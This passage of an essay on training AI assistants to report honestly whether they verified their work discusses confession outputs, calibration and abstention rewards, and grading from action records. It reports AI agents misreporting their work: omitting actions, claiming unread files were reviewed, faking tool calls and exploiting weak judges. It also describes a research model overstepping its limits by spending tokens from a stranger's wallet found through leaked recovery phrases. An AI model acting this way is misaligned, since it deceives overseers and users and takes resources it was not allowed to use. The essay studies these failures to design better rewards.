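A case from June 2026 shows how an agent can break a duty to disclose. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, an OpenAI research model needed tokens to deploy a program on a test version of the Ethereum network. The free sources failed, so the model tried published recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and found a wallet with enough tokens. It considered whether using them was ethical, decided that they had no real value and spent some. Its final report mentioned neither the search nor the wallet. OpenAI found out three months later, when it extended its monitoring to old records.

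The agent left out an action it had taken rather than a check it had skipped. The Spec's principle on communicating side effects was nine months old by then. One incident with a research model is little evidence of how often this happens, and OpenAI may not have finished training that model to follow the Spec. But the incident shows that publishing a relevant rule does not guarantee an accurate report.

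OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind the text, training can't cover every situation, and models may generalize from it in unintended ways. Training can also inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. Ratings that penalize notes would be this kind of bug. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, after the October 2026 revision, OpenAI acknowledged its current models didn't yet fully reflect the text and said it was exploring new training methods.

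User feedback can work against such a specification. In March 2026, OpenAI cited user feedback when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on the day of the October revision, OpenAI also made GPT-6 more concise for free and Go users. Neither change was aimed at verification notes, and shorter answers with fewer stock warnings could make the remaining notes easier to see. But if the training behind such updates doesn't distinguish useful notes from empty caveats, it could remove both.

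### A rule that a grader could apply

"Be honest about what you did" is a good principle but a poor grading standard, because a judge can accept the date function delivered without a note as honest. A developer could add a narrower rule: "If you deliver code and did not run its final version, say so, and name the check that matters most to the user." This specifies when the model must include a note and makes clear that omitting it breaks the rule.

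The rule then has to be part of the grading on ordinary coding tasks. If it appears only in a small set of tasks about honesty, while most coding tasks score just the code, the model may learn to write the note only when a prompt looks like a test of honesty. The judge also needs to see the commands and their results so it can check for a successful run after the last edit. If there is none, the judge fails a response that says "tested and working" or omits the note. If the agent did run the final code, the judge fails a response that says "I have not run this", which keeps the note from becoming boilerplate.

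If the model summarized a paper without opening it, the judge would look for a step that retrieved the text and find none. In a chat without tools, the judge's instructions would only need to say that the assistant could not run code or open links. Graders would still have to judge which check matters most to the user, and they will sometimes get it wrong. But they would no longer have to rely on taste to identify the most harmful errors, which are claiming a check that never happened and saying nothing about the lack of one.

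Such a rule stops working in cases like the factorization task, where the user asks for a procedure that the model carries out only in its reasoning, so there is no log to check. A grader could require the intermediate steps in the answer, but users wouldn't want to read 1,860 divisions. A specification can still forbid false claims about such procedures, but if the judge can't detect them, training may teach the model to make them anyway.

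## Can a reward be designed so that an honest note pays?

A developer could reward honest verification notes by computing part of the reward from a record of what the assistant did. No developer appears to have published a training run that did this and counted the notes. The closest published methods reward an assistant for confessing that it broke instructions, admitting that a task is impossible, stating accurate confidence or declining to answer. An assistant could earn any of these rewards and still hand over an untested function without saying it was untested.

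### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to stop penalizing admissions. After the model answers, the developer's system prompts it for a second output, the confession. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or close calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

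In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. These labels come close to a false claim of verification because they suggest that the model had counted. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

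OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke violations. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it didn't confess must be higher. If it broke an instruction in half of the cases, for example, it failed to confess about one violation in eleven.

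In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which got worse while their scores rose. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI says this happened because a true account is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would convince a judge. Almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

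A model should find it easier to confess to a skipped test than to an error it hasn't noticed. But it can write "I ran the tests" as easily as "I did not run the tests", so the judge would need to see the record of what the model did to check this kind of confession.

The developer requests the confession and the user sees only the answer, so even an accurate confession is not a verification note. If raters prefer the date function without the note, the model still gets a higher reward for leaving the note out, and can then get a second reward for confessing. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and also keep the reward for its original misbehavior.

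A confession also reports only whether the model followed instructions, and a user who asks for a date function may never mention testing. The model could then truthfully confess that it followed every instruction, even if it never tested the function. A developer could fix this by adding a field to the confession for checks the model did not make, and having software copy that field into the message the user reads. This would work only if user ratings did not affect the reward for the confession. Otherwise, raters' dislike of notes would pressure the model to omit them from the confession as well as the answer.

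### Admitting that a task is impossible

OpenAI also rewarded admissions in the answer itself when it trained GPT-5, a model it released. According to the system card, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, some browsing tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to a missing image. The table shows how often GPT-5 Thinking and the older o3 gave deceptive answers in tests of this kind.

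| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

A monitor that read the models' reasoning also flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's in a representative set of conversations. The two models differ in many ways, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement. Most of these admissions are failure disclosures, although "I cannot see the image" also closely resembles a note that the assistant hasn't seen a source.

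The improvement may not extend to work that is possible but tedious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, in tasks such as vetting mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service. All the files fit in the models' working memory. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line found only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs.

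An AI judge then sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent told the user. This gave a direct count of verification notes and silent omissions, which the studies of work reports described earlier lacked.

| Models | Incomplete reviews | Disclosed the gap | Silent omission | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |
| Claude (three models) | 189 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
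| GPT-5.6 (three models) | 219 | 6% | 45% | 48% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it began rewarding honest admissions, yet the models disclosed that their work was incomplete in only 14 of 219 incomplete reviews. They might have done worse without that training, and the researchers designed the tasks to be demanding. But a model that learns to admit that a file is missing may not learn to admit that it didn't open a file it had. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported. In that case, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Training would therefore need tasks on which an agent is likely to skip a check it could complete.

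The results for Grok-4.6 show the danger of penalizing only false claims. The model made the fewest false claims in this test, but it also had the highest rate of silent omission and usually didn't tell the user when its review was incomplete.

### Accurate confidence

Another approach is to reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

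R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, its reward is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. Stating 100% gives a reward of 1 or −1, which averages 0.40, and stating 50% averages 0.45. Stating the true probability p always gives the highest average reward, which is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

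Not every penalty for inaccurate forecasts has this second property. If RLCR used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average. A model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With a reward for correctness alone, the model had a calibration error of 37 percentage points and an accuracy of 63.0%. With RLCR, the error was 3 points and the accuracy was 62.1%. On six other datasets, the error was 21 points with RLCR, 46 with the correctness reward and 40 before training.

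RLCR would give a model a reason to test the date function. If untested functions are right 85% of the time and tested ones 97%, as in the earlier illustration, testing raises the average reward from 0.72 to 0.94, before any deduction for running the test. But a model that correctly states 85% confidence can get the 0.72 without mentioning that it did not test the function.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, described earlier, has the same limit. It mainly rewards a match between a model's stated confidence and how consistently the model answers over several attempts. It gives extra weight to answers for which the model accurately predicts how good that match is. Under this standard, a model that wrote equivalent untested functions every time could honestly report high confidence.

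### Declining to answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. By the earlier formula for penalizing errors, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult, and varied the reward for declining. Each row of the table adds up to 100%.

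| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| 0, with a simple rule-based verifier | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

A reward of 0 for declining cut wrong answers by more than half and increased right ones. A reward of 0.5 made the model decline more often but lowered accuracy by about six points.

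In the last row, the researchers replaced the AI judge that checked answers with a simple rule, and the model almost completely stopped answering, probably because the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, but the rule accepts only 70% of right answers. The model then gains a point 42% of the time and loses one 58% of the time, for an average of −0.16, so "I don't know" scores higher. Similarly, a grader that often failed to recognize real tests would teach an assistant to stop testing, or at least to stop reporting its tests.

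Even with a good verifier, this reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model looked it up or remembered it. It also treats the admission as a replacement for the answer, but a user who asks for a date function usually wants both the function and the note, not "I don't know".

### A reward computed from the record

The grading rule at the end of the previous section compares the assistant's final message with the record of what it did. A developer could assign points based on that comparison.

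Suppose a note earns g points when the record confirms that no test was run, but loses d in ratings. Omitting the note loses m when the user would assume a test was run. A completed check earns v and, as before, loses c. The table uses the invented values d = 0.4 (about the size of a 60–40 preference against the note), g = 0.2, m = 0.3 and v = 0.6.

| What the assistant does | Score | Easy check (c = 0.3) | Hard check (c = 0.9) |
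|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the code and reports it | v − c | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Skips the test and says so | g − d | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Skips the test and doesn't mention it | −m | −0.3 | −0.3 |

As testing gets harder, the best option switches from testing to including the note at c = 0.8. The note's negative score doesn't matter, because training responds only to differences between scores.

Writing the note scores only 0.1 more than omitting it here, which might not be enough. If the assistant cannot test at all and starts out writing the note half the time, the earlier formula with β = 0.1 predicts notes in about 73% of answers after training. Raising m to 0.6 would increase this to 98%. A developer could also lower d by repairing the reward model, as researchers have done for hedges. If earlier training has eliminated the notes, the developer would first need to train on examples that contain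 them.

A false "tested and working" would earn 0.6 if nobody checked the record, more than any honest option, because the assistant gets v without losing c. So a false claim that the record exposes must score below −0.3, the worst honest score in the table. A penalty of 1 point would be enough if the grader caught every false claim.

Some existing training includes parts of this design. ParaAgent's judge caps the reward for claims that the tool results do not support, and Cursor trained Composer to make fewer unsupported claims. Both discourage false claims, but neither is known to reward an accurate note or penalize an omission. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task, and say researchers have yet to test whether such feedback makes reports more faithful without slowing the work.

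### Boilerplate notes and skipped checks

An assistant could add "I have not run this" to every answer to collect g, but the record would show that the note is false when the assistant has run the code. To stop the assistant from listing irrelevant checks it has not run, a developer should give g at most once per answer, and only for a note about a check that could change what the user does next.

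Yang and colleagues suggest a test for such a reward. A researcher would write three reports on the same work: one that overstates the result, one that describes it accurately, and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate report should get the highest reporting score. The test would catch a reward that favors an assistant for withdrawing claims about work it had done.

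Setting g too high would also teach the assistant to write a note instead of running an easy test. With c = 0.3 and the other values in the table, the note beats silence only if g is above 0.1, and testing beats the note only if g is below 0.7. At c = 0.7, the upper limit falls to 0.3. *Honesty Is a Race* found a similar upper limit for bug reports, above which models called correct programs buggy.

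Giving v for evidence also matters, because a model may stop checking if it can earn the reward without checking. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge whether programs would pass a hidden set of tests. About 85% of the programs in training would not, so the model could do well by rejecting most of them without examining them. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, average tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to less than one. The reward rose during training, while accuracy on validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. In response, the researchers gave little credit for a correct rejection unless the model also supplied an input on which the program demonstrably failed.

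### Checks that prove little

If any test earns v, an assistant can earn it by running a test that cannot fail. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that when a judge looks for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent can satisfy it by running the same test command several times. The paper counters this with automatic rules that deduct a point for patterns such as consecutive repetition or commands that do nothing. The rules never add points, so an agent cannot gain from them by producing more activity.

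A stronger remedy is to reward tests that can tell good code from bad. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixes a software bug and writes a test for its own fix. The training software then creates broken versions of the fix and rewards the agent for the share its test catches. The agent loses 0.5 points if its test accepts a wrong fix and 0.25 if it rejects a correct one. For the date function, a broken version might swap the day and month, and a test that tried only "3 March 2025" would probably miss this because the day and month are both 3.

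On a fixed set of correct and incorrect fixes, this training raised the share of correct fixes among those that passed the agent's tests from 26.8% to 41.7%. The share of bugs that the agent fixed on its first attempt also rose, from 35.2% to 43.0%. But even after training, most of the fixes in this set that passed the tests were wrong. So a truthful "I tested this and it passed" can give a user too much confidence, and a better report would say what the test covered.

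Mohsin and colleagues call the 0.5- and 0.25-point penalties an "honesty" term, but the penalties depend on whether the test reaches the right verdict, not on whether the agent tells the user what it tested. An agent could earn the full reward for a good test and never mention it, or mention a test of an earlier version. The method would be a good way to decide when to award v for a check, but the agent's report to the user would still need its own score.

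### Records that leave things out

A record can show that a paper's text reached the model, but not that the model understood it. In the file-review study, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file retrieved fewer than half of the distinct lines. Agents that had retrieved all the lines needed to find a planted defect still failed to report it 16.8% of the time. A grader that accepted "I read the paper" after one successful download would therefore reward a claim that the record doesn't support. It should give credit only for narrower statements, such as "I opened the paper and searched it for the number of participants".

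*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that even an accurate record of a search can lead a grader to reward an outdated fact if the search used an old copy of the web. It also warns that a reward based on an inaccurate log can credit work that never happened. The grader therefore needs the original commands and outputs, not the agent's summary of them. If the agent delegated part of the work, the grader also needs the helper agents' records. Otherwise, the agent could repeat a helper's false claim without contradicting its own record.

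*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes two mismatches that a complete record can expose. In one, an agent knows that a tool call failed but reports that it succeeded. In the other, which the paper calls phantom invocation, the agent claims to have run a command that doesn't appear in the record and invents the result. A program can often detect both without judging the quality of the work.

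But a reward based on the record gives agents a reason to tamper with it. According to Smyth and colleagues, the evaluation organization METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from an incident with OpenAI agents. The agents had expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts. Developers should therefore keep the record in software the agent cannot edit, and the grader should ignore any tool output that appears only in the agent's own text.

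Models can also use tools for the wrong purpose. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviors it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A grader that only counted tool calls would probably credit this as checking.

### Detector errors

Many claims are too complex for a simple program to check, so the grader would need a detector such as FaithDetector, which missed about 13% of unfaithful claims. Suppose a false claim earns v = 0.6 when the detector misses it. The honest note scores −0.2 in the example with the hard check, so the false claim must score less than that on average for the note to be the better choice.

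| Share of false claims caught | Smallest penalty that makes the note pay |
|---|---|
| 87% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.74 |
| 30% | 2.07 |

A developer might compensate for a weak detector with a very large penalty, but false alarms limit how large the penalty can be. With a penalty of 1 point, running the easy check and reporting it accurately earns more reward than writing the note as long as the detector wrongly flags fewer than 31% of such reports. With a penalty of 5 points, the limit falls to 9%. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims, so if its errors were independent, an accurate report with ten claims would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. An assistant trained this way could learn to make fewer claims about its work, including true ones.

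*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) suggests that language models may be especially prone to such false alarms. Models were given a verified record and asked whether a source had reported honestly. They caught false reporters but also condemned some honest ones, and irrelevant details such as wording affected the results. The test was small. The models also had to answer immediately, so models that can reason first might do better.

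The pattern of a detector's errors matters as well as their number. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent may still benefit from honesty if its evaluators' mistakes are random, but may learn to exploit mistakes it can predict. In the table, a detector that catches 87% of false claims needs only a small penalty. But if it catches every false claim about tests and none about reading papers, no penalty will deter the second kind. A developer should therefore measure the detector's errors separately for each kind of claim, and do so again during training as the assistant's reports change.
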